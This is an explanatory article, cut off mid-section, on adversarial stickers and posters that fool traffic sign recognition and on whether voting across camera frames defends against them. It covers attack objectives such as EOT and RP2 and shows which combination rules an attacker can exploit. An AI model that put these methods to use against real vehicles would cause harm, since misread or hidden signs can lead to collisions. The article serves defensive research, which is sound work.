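# Multi-frame temporal consistency as a defense against adversarial traffic signs

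## How a car reads a sign over many frames, and the case for waiting until they agree

Traffic sign recognition is the driver-assistance function that finds road signs in a car's camera images, interprets them, and either shows the result to the driver or passes it to the software that controls speed and braking. It is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that 13 of them use a windshield camera for sign recognition.

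The software consists mostly of neural networks, and someone who alters the input in the right way can make them give a wrong answer. On a road sign, a few stickers may be enough. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 published attacks of this kind and dates the first ones to 2017.

One proposed defense, which needs no new hardware, is for the car to wait until its readings of a sign agree across frames. The car sees each sign in dozens of frames as it approaches, from changing distances and angles. A sticker that works in one frame may fail in others, so waiting may defeat the attack.

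### From camera frame to dashboard

The camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames, often 30 a second. The software then works roughly as follows:

1. A detector, which is a neural network for locating objects, searches the frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a traffic sign.
2. The software cuts out the contents of each box. This cut-out is the crop.
3. A classifier, usually a second neural network, takes the crop and assigns a probability to every sign type it knows. The most probable type becomes the label for that frame.
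4. A tracker compares the boxes in successive frames and links those that seem to show the same physical sign. The resulting record is a track.
5. A combination rule, such as a majority vote, turns the labels along the track into one decision.
6. The decision goes to the dashboard display or to the driving controls.

Some designs use a single network that locates and labels signs in one pass, and some run the tracker before the classifier. A design may also filter signs near the end. The Qualcomm system described in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) marks signs as irrelevant if they face away from the car, belong to another road or stand more than 100 m ahead, so that the planning software can ignore them.

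### How many frames a sign gets

The approach is the stretch of driving from when the camera can first make out a sign until the car passes it. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), an approach that starts 50 m from the sign lasts about 4.5 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 134 frames.

The camera captures a frame every 37 cm, so only about 27 of the 134 frames come from the last 10 m, where the sign is large and sharp. According to Lazar and colleagues, a sign 200 m away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so with the same camera that sign would be about 40 pixels wide at 50 m and 200 at 10 m.

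Recorded driving gives a somewhat lower count. *Comparative Analysis of Traffic Sign Tracking Methods* (Moutahir, 2025) uses smartphone video shot at 30 frames per second on roads in Pima County, Arizona. The data contain 520,497 annotated boxes on 6,128 sign tracks, an average of about 85 frames, or 2.8 seconds, per sign. The figure is similar on a fast road, where a car moving at 30 m/s covers the Qualcomm system's 100 m planning range in 3.3 seconds, or 100 frames.

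The car can't check every frame the camera records, though, because running the networks takes time. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) drove for 55 minutes with a recognition system running on a small $399 computer. The system handled about 16 frames a second and ran the detector on every third one, or about five times a second. At that rate, the detector would check only about 22 of the 134 frames in the example. Neighboring frames are also nearly identical. At 40 m from the sign, moving 37 cm closer changes its apparent size by less than 1%, so 134 frames are far from 134 independent tests.

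### Several frames for ordinary accuracy

Engineers had a reason to combine frames even without attackers. *Exploiting temporal and spatial constraints in traffic sign detection* (Šegvić, Brkić and colleagues) starts from the intuition that an object should be easier to detect accurately in a sequence of images than in a single image. *Improved Traffic Sign Detection in Videos through Reasoning Effective RoI Proposals* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues) lists motion blur, changes of size, partial occlusion and bad viewing angles as causes of error in single images. To the extent that such errors are scattered across the frames recorded as the car approaches the sign, the good frames can outweigh the bad ones.

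Small tests support combining frames. In *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2022) raised accuracy on a set of Italian signs from 96.03% to 100% by classifying two or three images together. However, the test had only 123 sequences and sorted the signs into nine broad categories.

Mishra and colleagues ran a harder test, on night-time video of dense city traffic in India. Labels from single frames were right for 64.75% of sign instances, with missed signs counted as errors. Their system, Edge-TSR, then kept the five latest labels for each track and locked a label once it made up at least three of the five with high enough average confidence. It replaced a locked label only when another reached the same count with clearly higher confidence. This raised accuracy to 75.33% and added 0.07 milliseconds of processing per frame processed.

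Voting alone produced almost none of that gain. With the vote but without the lock, accuracy was 65.17%. If labeling errors were independent from frame to frame, a three-in-five vote would raise 65% to about 76%. Missed signs do not explain the shortfall, because the full system used the same detector and reached 75%. The wrong labels probably come in runs. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a partly covered sign whose label switches between two similar types over several seconds, which a vote over a few neighboring frames cannot fix.

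Waiting for confirmation also makes the system miss some real signs. When Mishra and colleagues added their tracking, label smoothing and filtering to a competing model, YOLO-TS, its accuracy fell from 72.90% to 66.98%, partly because a filter relabeled small boxes as unknown and partly because the tracker withheld detections, mostly faint ones, from tracks it had not yet confirmed. Lazar and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf trackers, which raised precision (the share of reported signs that were real) from 0.66 to 0.70 and 0.72 but lowered recall (the share of real signs that were reported) from 0.73 to 0.68 and 0.69. Their own tracker, which models how a sign grows and moves across the image as the car approaches, raised precision to 0.71 and recall to 0.74.

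These error rates limit how strict a defense can be. On the Indian video, a third of the single-frame results were wrong even without an attack, so a car that required every frame to agree would reject many genuine signs.

### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong output. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) write the altered image as x̃ = x₀ + Δ, where x₀ is the original image and Δ is the perturbation, and they limit the size of Δ to ε. An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong label and untargeted if it aims for any wrong label.

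The formula applies to an attacker who can edit the pixels. An attacker at the roadside can only change the sign, by covering it with a printed poster, putting stickers on part of it or shining light on it. The same physical pattern then produces a different Δ in every frame, depending on distance, angle, light and blur. Defenders hope to exploit this variation, since the attacker chooses the pattern only once and the car photographs it 134 times.

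Attacks on signs have three possible aims:

- A hiding attack changes a real sign so that the system stops detecting it. The car passes a stop sign and the display stays empty.
- An appearing attack uses a pattern, such as a printed poster, to make the system report a sign that is not there. Wang and colleagues count unexpected emergency braking among the possible results of attacks on sign recognition.
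- A misreading attack changes a real sign so that the system reports a different one. Pavlitska and colleagues show a stop sign that a classifier labels as a 45 km/h speed limit, and a 100 km/h sign that comes out as 40.

Unlike a hiding attack, which has to fool the detector, a misreading attack can target the classifier alone. GhostStripe, an optical attack from *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), does this with negligible effect on detection.

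Other sensors offer little help with a misread sign. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that sign recognition depends on camera images alone, so LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot correct its errors. The Qualcomm system does use LiDAR, because the reflective coating on signs returns a strong signal. LiDAR may detect a sign that the camera missed, but the system still relies on the camera to read the number on it.

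Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the target model, including its structure and internal weights, and can calculate which pattern will do the most damage. In a black-box transfer attack, they make the pattern on a substitute model and try it on the unknown target. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat to cars on sale, since manufacturers keep their models secret and nobody has a general way to reconstruct them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defense. Against a car that combines frames, such an attacker would optimize the pattern for the whole approach instead of a single photograph.

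An attack's per-frame success rate is the share of single frames in which it has its intended effect. System-level success means that the attack changes what the car finally displays or does. The two measures can differ because of the steps between the classifier and the dashboard. The multi-frame defense is meant to prevent system-level success, even though the attack may still work on some frames.

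### The argument and its five premises

Lu, Sibai and colleagues made an early case for combining frames in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They argued that a perturbed stop sign fools the detector only from a small range of distances, so the car should still find the sign "by a simple rolling majority voting algorithm over the frames". They left open whether anyone could build a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact.

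Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The car gets many frames of each sign. This is false where a bend, a parked truck or a slow computer cuts the approach to a few usable looks.
2. The attack fails in a good share of those frames. This is false if the pattern keeps its effect across the distances and angles of a normal approach.
3. The failures fall where the combination rule can use them. This is false if the successful frames bunch together for long enough to carry the decision.
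4. The tracker links the frames correctly to one sign. This is false if it splits one sign into two tracks, or merges two signs into one.
5. There is time to wait. This is false if the frames agree only after the car should have begun to brake.

If all five hold, the car reaches the right decision despite misreading some frames, but an attacker needs to break only one of the five.

Having enough frames is the least doubtful of these conditions on ordinary roads, with some exceptions. Mishra and colleagues found that signs in view for two or three seconds at 71 km/h left enough time to settle on a label, but in a small number of high-speed frames the sign disappeared too soon. They say this is most likely to happen with junction advisory and motorway exit signs.

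The timing of the failures matters as well as their number. Suppose an attack succeeds in 54 of the 134 frames, or 40%, and the car reads the rest correctly. If the successes are spread evenly, two in every five frames, a vote over the latest five labels is always right. If they form one unbroken run, the vote is wrong for about 1.8 seconds, or 20 m of road. The pattern of failures needed to defeat a rule also depends on the type of attack. If a rule accepts a sign after a few detections, a hiding attack must succeed almost without a break, while an appearing attack needs only a short run of successes. A stricter rule makes hiding attacks easier and appearing attacks harder.

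Linking goes wrong even without an attacker. In Moutahir's recordings, the tracker sometimes gave a sign a new identity when it reappeared from behind an obstruction, so the new track started without the evidence already collected. The tracker also sometimes merged signs on adjacent poles, so the labels of one sign counted as votes on another.

The record on ordinary errors supports the defense less than it appears to. Lu and colleagues observed from repeated photographs in the same setting that "detector errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". They offered this as a way to tell the two apart, but it also limits what a vote across frames can do. More frames from the same spot help correct random errors, but if an attack works from that spot, most of them will repeat the wrong answer. Extra frames then help only as the car's view of the sign changes.

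## Rules for combining frames, and what each assumes

A combination rule sets how many readings must agree and how much each frame counts, and both affect which attacks get through.

Suppose the car has to decide whether to report a stop sign. Let r_t = 1 if the system reads a stop sign in frame t, and r_t = 0 if it finds nothing or reads a different sign. Common rules are:

- A majority vote over n frames reports the sign if r_t = 1 in more than half of them.
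- A k-of-n rule reports the sign if r_t = 1 in at least k of the latest n frames.
- A k-consecutive rule reports the sign once r_t = 1 in k frames in a row. One miss resets the count to zero.
- A confidence-weighted sum replaces the yes-or-no vote with the model's confidence s_t, a number from 0 to 1, and gives each frame a weight w_t. It reports the sign if the sum of w_t × s_t is more than half the sum of the weights.
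- Acceptance on first detection reports the sign as soon as r_t = 1 in any frame, and keeps reporting it.

Definitions of the majority vote vary. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), which combines several models instead of several frames, requires a label to get more than half of the votes and otherwise gives no output. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses the most frequent label, even if it has less than half of the votes, and settles ties in favor of the latest frame. If ten frames produce four votes for a stop sign, three for a yield sign and three for a speed limit, the car reports nothing under the first definition and a stop sign under the second.

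Tracking software also uses the k-consecutive rule, and applies it in reverse to delete an object after a run of misses. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) applies the same idea to attacks, counting only those that last longer than the run of misses a tracker tolerates.

### One record of ten frames

Suppose a car approaching a sign captures ten frames, numbered from far to near, and an attack works in frames 1 to 6 but fails in frames 7 to 10. RP2, a sticker attack from 2018, behaved roughly like this when Wang and colleagues printed it and tested it outdoors with full knowledge of the target model. It hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25–30 m, but in only 10% at 5–10 m.

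If the attack hides a real stop sign, the system reads the sign only in frames 7 to 10. If the attack creates a fake one, the system reads it only in frames 1 to 6. In the weighted sum, each frame's weight is its frame number, and the confidence is 1 whenever the system reads a sign. The system calculates the majority vote and the weighted sum over all ten frames, after frame 10. The other rules can accept a sign earlier and then keep it.

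| Rule | Real stop sign under a hiding attack | Fake stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | Accepted at frame 7: attack fails | Accepted at frame 1: attack succeeds |
| 3 of the latest 5 | Accepted at frame 9: attack fails | Accepted at frame 3: attack succeeds |
| Majority of 10 | 4 votes, rejected: attack succeeds | 6 votes, accepted: attack succeeds |
| 7 consecutive | Never accepted: attack succeeds | Never accepted: attack fails |
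| Weighted sum | 34 of 55, accepted: attack fails | 21 of 55, rejected: attack fails |

Accepting a sign on first detection defeats the hiding attack, because one good frame is enough, but it also lets the fake sign through immediately. Requiring detection in seven consecutive frames rejects the fake sign but lets the hiding attack succeed. A majority vote fails against both attacks, because each controls six of the ten frames.

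Only the weighted sum gets both cases right. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, suggest giving more weight to images taken as the car gets closer to the sign. This weighting works here because the attack fails at close range. If the attack instead worked in the four near frames and failed in the six far ones, the weighted sum would get both cases wrong and the majority vote would get both right. Some attacks do work at close range. FTE, which Wang and colleagues also printed, hid the stop sign in 89% of frames in the last 5 m and in only 3% at 15–20 m.

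The weighted sum also depends on how confident the model is. If its confidence in the four near frames were below about 0.81, the total would drop under half and the system would still miss the stop sign. High confidence does not guarantee a correct label. When Mishra and colleagues showed their system signs from outside its training categories, it mainly failed by giving wrong labels with high confidence. The weighted sum is also slow to correct the error. A car that recalculated it after every frame would report the fake sign through frame 8 and drop it only at frame 9.

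A misreading attack causes both problems because it replaces the right label with a wrong one. Suppose the car misreads the stop sign as a 45 km/h limit in the six far frames. It then reports 45 km/h under the majority vote or acceptance on first detection, no sign if it needs seven matching frames in a row, and the stop sign under the weighted sum.

### Why a stricter rule helps one attack and hinders the other

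The pattern in the table holds for any rule that counts frames equally and accepts a sign after k readings out of n. Let h be the number of frames in which a hiding attack works, and f the number in which an appearing attack works. The car accepts the real sign if n − h is at least k, and rejects the fake sign if f is less than k. Both attacks can therefore be stopped only if f + h is less than n. In the toy record, f and h are both 6 and n is 10, so no value of k stops both. If k is 4 or lower, the car accepts the fake sign. If k is 7 or higher, it misses the real sign, and if k is 5 or 6, it makes both errors. A majority vote stops both attacks if each works in fewer than half of the frames.

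In an extreme example from Wang and colleagues, an attack always works in one half of the car's approach to the sign and never in the other, so its per-frame success rate is 50%. If the car remembers the first detection, as several production cars do, an attack meant to hide a sign always fails, while one meant to create a false sign always succeeds.

Economists know this trade-off from the study of committees. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, start from a model by Sah and Stiglitz in which a committee accepts a proposal if at least k of its n members approve. Unanimity keeps out bad proposals but also rejects more good ones, and a permissive rule does the reverse. They write the expected loss as:

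loss = P(reject a good case) + κ × P(accept a bad case)

κ is higher when bad cases are more common or when accepting one does more harm relative to rejecting a good one. Li and Hai prove that the best k never falls as κ rises.

For a car, a good case is a real sign and a bad case is anything else that the detector mistakes for one. Deliberate fakes are presumably rare, which favors a small k. But the detector's ordinary false alarms are also bad cases, and the harm from an error depends on the sign and the road. Detecting a phantom stop sign on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, and missing a real one at a junction could cause a side-on collision. A single k is therefore unlikely to be best for all sign types and roads.

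Accepting a label early can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of their system that locked a label on the first high-confidence prediction. Its accuracy was 62.64%, slightly worse than reading each frame on its own. The labels flickered less than with voting alone, but the system also locked in momentary mistakes.

### The arithmetic of independent frames

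The usual case for voting assumes that every frame has the same chance e of being wrong and that errors are independent. The chance that a majority of n frames is wrong, for odd n, is then a binomial sum:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(n − j), for j from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j frames are wrong. With 15 frames, the vote is wrong if at least eight frames are wrong. This happens about 5% of the time if the error rate per frame is 30%, and about 95% of the time if it is 70%. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes this effect. Adding voters makes the vote more accurate if each is right more than half of the time, and less accurate if each is wrong more than half of the time.

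The same sum gives the results for stricter and looser rules. Suppose an attack works in 30% of frames, independently, and the system reads the other frames correctly:

| Readings required, out of 15 | Chance of accepting a fake sign | Chance of missing a real sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 48.5% | 0.07% |
| 8 (majority) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 11 | 0.07% | 48.5% |
| 15 | Almost 0 | 99.5% |

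An attack that works in fewer than a third of frames will almost always create a fake sign under the loosest rule and hide a real one under the strictest.

Kaur and colleagues found a case where voting across frames made a detector's poor accuracy worse. They filmed traffic signs with and without adversarial stickers and ran several detectors that judge each frame "attacked" or "clean", so the votes were on those judgments and not on sign types. One detector compares the classifier's label before and after removing noise from the image. On a 35 mph sign with stickers, it was right in 34% of single frames. A majority vote over a 30-frame window lowered its accuracy to 26.6%, and a vote over all past frames lowered it to 11.2%. On stop signs with stickers, the same detector was right in 92.7% of single frames, and a vote over all past frames raised its accuracy to 100%.

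An attack with a per-frame success rate just above 50% can be enough to defeat a long vote, and adding frames in that situation helps the attacker.

### Errors that occur together

Real frames are not independent, because the sticker and the model stay the same throughout the approach and the lighting usually changes little.

Groß and colleagues measured how much this reduces the benefit of voting. They added realistic disturbances, such as rain, haze, darkness and dirt on the lens, to image series of German traffic signs recorded from an approaching car. Most disturbances stayed fixed within a series, as they would on a real drive. The classifier misclassified 7.89% of single images, and a majority vote over ten frames was still wrong in 3.69% of cases. If the errors had been independent at the same single-image rate, the vote would have been wrong in less than 0.1% of cases.

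Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence between frames to conditions that stay constant or change slowly, which lead to systematic mistakes. If frames were independent, multiplying their uncertainties would give the uncertainty of the combined result. When Groß and colleagues did this, the dependence made the estimates overconfident at almost every level.

According to *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), probabilistic trackers typically make the same assumption, treating detector errors as random over time, although missed objects and false detections can persist.

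A simple model from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), a study of group decisions, shows what correlation does to a vote. With probability ρ, all voters copy one common vote. Otherwise, they vote independently. Any two votes then have correlation ρ, and the majority is wrong with probability

ρ × e + (1 − ρ) × B

where B is the binomial result for independent votes. For 15 frames with a 30% error rate and ρ = 0.5, this gives 17.5% instead of 5%. With a 70% error rate it gives about 82% instead of 95%, so correlation slightly helps the defender when the attack works in most frames. In both cases it moves the result of the vote toward that of a single frame.

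Extreme rules lose even more of their protection when frames are correlated. If all 15 frames have to agree, an attack that works independently in 30% of frames creates a fake sign about once in 70 million approaches. In the copying model with ρ = 0.5, an attack with the same 30% rate creates one in 15% of approaches. By the same calculation, accepting a sign on first detection misses 15% of real signs instead of almost none. Li and Hai prove the general result for their own model of correlated votes: as the correlation approaches 1, any fixed committee performs like one member, whatever the value of k.

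Their experiments with AI models include a case close to that limit. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. When one model judged the same item several times, the median estimated correlation between its votes was 1.00, and a vote of three brought almost no improvement. The situation is similar when a car waits in front of a sign, because one model keeps judging nearly the same image.

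### The effective number of frames

A common way to express this loss is the effective number of frames: the number of independent frames whose average vote would vary as much as that of the correlated ones. If each vote has variance v and the average correlation between two votes is ρ, the average of n votes has variance v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. Setting this equal to v / n_eff gives:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

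With 30 frames and ρ = 0.5, n_eff is 1.9, so the 30 frames carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding frames never raises n_eff above 1/ρ, which is ten frames at ρ = 0.1 and two at ρ = 0.5.

A correlation near 0.5 is plausible for traffic signs. In the copying model, a correlation of about 0.47 would reproduce the 3.69% error that Groß and colleagues found after ten frames, making those frames equivalent to about two independent ones. This fit is rough because it ignores that their classifier made fewer errors as the sign grew larger. It also describes errors caused by weather and dirt, and a sticker designed to work from many positions could produce a higher correlation.

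The formula is useful for rough estimates, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical study of how groups of unreliable problem-solvers reach reliable answers, considers votes that are independent once the shared circumstances are known. It shows that as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the circumstances push accuracy below one half. If they never do, the majority still converges on the right answer, and correlation only makes it converge more slowly.

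Two invented stickers illustrate the difference:

- With sticker A, the system reads 85% of frames correctly on half of all approaches and 55% on the other half.
- With sticker B, it reads 77.5% correctly on four approaches out of five and 40% on the fifth.

Both stickers cause errors in 30% of frames, with a correlation of about 0.11. The formula therefore caps the effective number of frames at about nine for both, and a majority vote over nine independent frames would be wrong about 10% of the time. With enough frames, the vote's actual error rate falls to zero for sticker A but settles at 20% for sticker B, because most frames are wrong on one approach in five. An attacker would prefer sticker B, even though both stickers have the same per-frame success rate and effective number of frames.

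Research on human voting has reached a similar conclusion. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews extensions of Condorcet's theorem and notes that a single number cannot capture the effect of correlation between votes without further assumptions about its structure.

The formula also ignores the order of the errors, which a k-consecutive rule depends on. It uses only the average correlation, although neighboring frames resemble each other far more than distant ones do.

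### Frame rate and viewpoint

A faster camera raises n but does little to lower ρ. At ρ = 0.5, going from 30 frames to 60 raises the effective number of frames from 1.94 to 1.97. The true gain may be smaller, because each added frame falls between two existing ones and looks almost identical to both.

Mishra and colleagues found no benefit from analyzing frames at a higher rate in their system. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.54 when it analyzed every third frame of a video and 78.30 when it analyzed every frame. The voting window held five labels in both cases, so with every third frame the labels came from a stretch of road about three times as long. But when the system analyzed only every 30th frame, the score fell to 28.51, largely because the tracker could no longer link the detections and the window filled too slowly.

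Changes of distance and angle are more promising because they change how the sticker appears in the image. A closer view shows details that the camera could not resolve from farther away, and a different angle changes the sticker's apparent shape and how it reflects light. An attack that depends on particular details may stop working when they change. Errors before and after the change are then less correlated, as voting across frames requires.

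Most of the change in viewing angle happens when the car is close to the sign. If a sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path and the car drives at 25 mph, a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 80 frames between 50 m and 20 m from the sign, while the viewing angle grows from 3° to 9°. Between 20 m and 5 m, it records only about 40 frames, but the angle grows from 9° to 31°. The sign's apparent width grows by a factor of 2.5 over the first stretch and 4 over the second.

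A rule could compare readings from set distances, such as 40, 20, 10 and 5 m, instead of counting every frame equally. The sign would appear twice as large in each reading as in the one before. At 25 mph, though, the car covers the last 5 m in less than half a second, so it gets the most distinctive view with little time left to react. The comparison also fails if the sticker works at all four distances.

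## Whether a printed perturbation survives changes of distance and angle

The defense works only if a sticker or poster fails in a good share of the frames the car records as it approaches. Early tests in 2017 suggested that it would. Attackers then began optimizing their patterns for many views at once. Some recent posters work in most frames out to 30 m, but success still varies widely with distance.

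### The 2017 test with printed stop signs

Lu and colleagues based their argument for voting on an experiment with paper signs. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the signs out of 100 of the photos, and altered each one so that YOLO, a widely used detector, would miss it. They used three standard methods for altering digital images. The fast sign method shifts every pixel once by a fixed amount in the most damaging direction, the iterative method does the same in many smaller steps, and L-BFGS searches for a smaller change with the same effect. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

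They measured the result with the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after printing and photographing:

d = Σ C(X) × [1 − C(X′)] × C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) × [1 − C(X′)]

X is a clean sign, X′ is its altered version, and T is the process of printing and photographing it. C is 1 if the detector finds the sign and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of signs that the detector finds when clean but misses when altered. The numerator is the number of those that it finds again in the photo of the altered print.

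| Print | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

Moving the camera back from 0.5 m to 1.5 m raised the destruction rate of the iterative attack from 32% to 86%. This is weaker evidence for the defense than it looks, because YOLO found about as many altered signs at both distances (29 and 27 out of 100), while the number of clean signs it found fell from 65 to 28. The published rates fit a count of only those signs whose clean print YOLO found at the same distance (21 of 65 at 0.5 m and 24 of 28 at 1.5 m). At 1.5 m, then, the perturbation made almost no difference, but YOLO missed most signs with or without it, so a car at that distance has few correct readings to vote with.

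The experiment also covered only a small part of an approach. A sheet of A4 paper is 21 cm wide and a large American stop sign is 76 cm wide, so the two distances correspond to about 1.8 m and 5.4 m from a real sign. A car travelling at 25 mph covers the last 5.4 m in about half a second.

Lu and colleagues also stuck larger prints on a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, running YOLO on two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary detection error.

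The main weakness of both tests is that all three methods optimize a pattern for one digital image without taking the viewpoint into account. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO wasted effort on outputs unrelated to the stop sign. Their results show only that a pattern made for one view often fails in others.

### Fine and coarse patterns

A camera pixel records the average color of a small patch of the sign, and the patch grows with distance. The sign in the earlier example is 200 pixels wide at 10 m and 40 at 50 m, so if it is a 76 cm stop sign, each pixel covers about 4 mm at 10 m and 19 mm at 50 m. A checkerboard of 1 cm squares is clear at 10 m, but at 50 m each pixel averages about four squares and the pattern becomes an almost even gray. A sticker 10 cm wide is still about five pixels across at 50 m.

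The perturbations that Lu and colleagues made for YOLO were mostly fine-grained. Those they made for a sign classifier were coarser, and they tested prints of these on YOLO. With the fast sign method, the destruction rate of the coarser patterns fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m, so the attack held up better from farther away. These figures seem to rest on only 20 and 9 signs, but they fit Lu and colleagues' view that a perturbation works best at one particular distance and weakens at others.

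### Optimizing for many views at once

An attacker can include the changes of view in the optimization. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation, or EOT. An ordinary attack looks for an image x′ that makes the target label as probable as possible in a single view. EOT looks for the x′ that maximizes an average:

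E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

- t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size, a change of brightness or added noise. E is the average over all the transformations that the attacker expects.
- P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label y* after the transformation.
- d(t(x′), t(x)) is the visible difference between the altered and the original image, also after the transformation.
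- λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping that difference small.

At each step, the program picks a few random transformations, calculates how each pixel affects the result under them, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most on average.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 flat images in simulation. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of random views. They then 3D-printed, in color, a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photos of each from many sides. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photos and the baseball an espresso in 59%. In the remaining photos, it usually gave another wrong label. It recognized the turtle in 2% of photos and the baseball in 10%.

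These tests covered a narrow range of sizes. The flat images varied in scale from 0.9 to 1.4, which matches the change in a sign's apparent size as a car drives from 50 m to about 32 m away. Athalye and colleagues noted that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally needs a larger perturbation.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to road signs. Their method, RP2, looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

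λ × ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y* ) ]

- M is a mask that confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign. The attacker can shape it to resemble graffiti.
- ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and λ sets how much size counts.
- NPS, the non-printability score, rises if the pattern uses colors that a printer cannot reproduce.
- xᵢ is one image from a collection of views. The collection includes real photos of the sign from different distances and angles, because simulated views alone may miss physical effects.
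- Tᵢ shifts and warps the stickers to match the position of the sign in that image.
- J measures how far the classifier's output f is from the target label y*, and E averages this over the collection.

Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to classify signs by voting over several frames, so they tested the attack over a range of positions. They first photographed a stop sign from 15 positions between 1.5 m and 12 m away. The angles went up to 60° at the closest distance, but beyond about 6 m all the photos were head-on. A poster covering the whole sign and a set of black and white stickers each made the classifier report a speed limit of 45 in all 15 photos. Stickers resembling graffiti worked in 10 of the 15, and four of the five failures were at 1.5 m.

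They then fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign while driving toward it on a straight road at up to 20 mph, from 76 m away until they passed it. They classified every tenth frame. The poster produced the intended label in 100% of these frames. The stickers did so in 84.8%, and a similar set made for a second classifier in 87.5%. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference. In all three cases, a majority vote over the sampled frames would have given the wrong speed limit.

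### The objection that cropping did the work

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign by hand before running the classifier. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that this removed most of the difficulty. They ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photos and videos. Both found every altered stop sign in the photos, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues thought the effect too obvious to need significance tests, and they gave no counts by distance.

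Their explanation was that a tight crop, resized to the classifier's standard 32 by 32 pixels, looks much the same whether the sign is near or far. The pixel arithmetic supports this. With the camera in the example above, a stop sign is still more than 32 pixels wide at 60 m, so the classifier works with much the same coarse image for most of the approach. A detector has to find the sign in the full picture, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern appears at varying positions within the box. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which the attacker can't change.

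Eykholt and colleagues gave some evidence on inexact boxes by cropping the signs at random, with most of the sign still in the picture. The stickers then produced the intended label in 70% of images for one classifier and 60% for the other. Cropping made the attacker's intended label less common, but the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of images, respectively.

How much the objection matters depends on the car. Many systems pass a crop from a detector to a separate classifier, which removes much of the variation in size that the defense relies on. For a misreading attack on such a system, the tests by Eykholt and colleagues are more relevant than Lu and colleagues allowed. The October test was also a transfer test, since nobody had optimized those stickers for YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could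 fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### Attacks on detectors from farther away

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried to fool detectors over a longer range than earlier printed attacks, whose reach they put at 12 m or less. They built separate methods for hiding and appearing attacks, both using full knowledge of the target model, YOLO v3.

The hiding attack lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign and also changed the features that the network computes in its earlier layers. The optimization placed the sign in realistic street scenes because detectors respond to the background as well as the object.

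For the appearing attack, Zhao and colleagues put one pattern inside another. The program adjusts the whole poster when it is small in the simulated image, and only the center when it is large. The whole poster then acts as a small stop sign from far away, and the center alone does so from close up. Both patterns target the part of YOLO v3 that detects small objects, which the researchers considered easier to fool because it has fewer pixels to work with.

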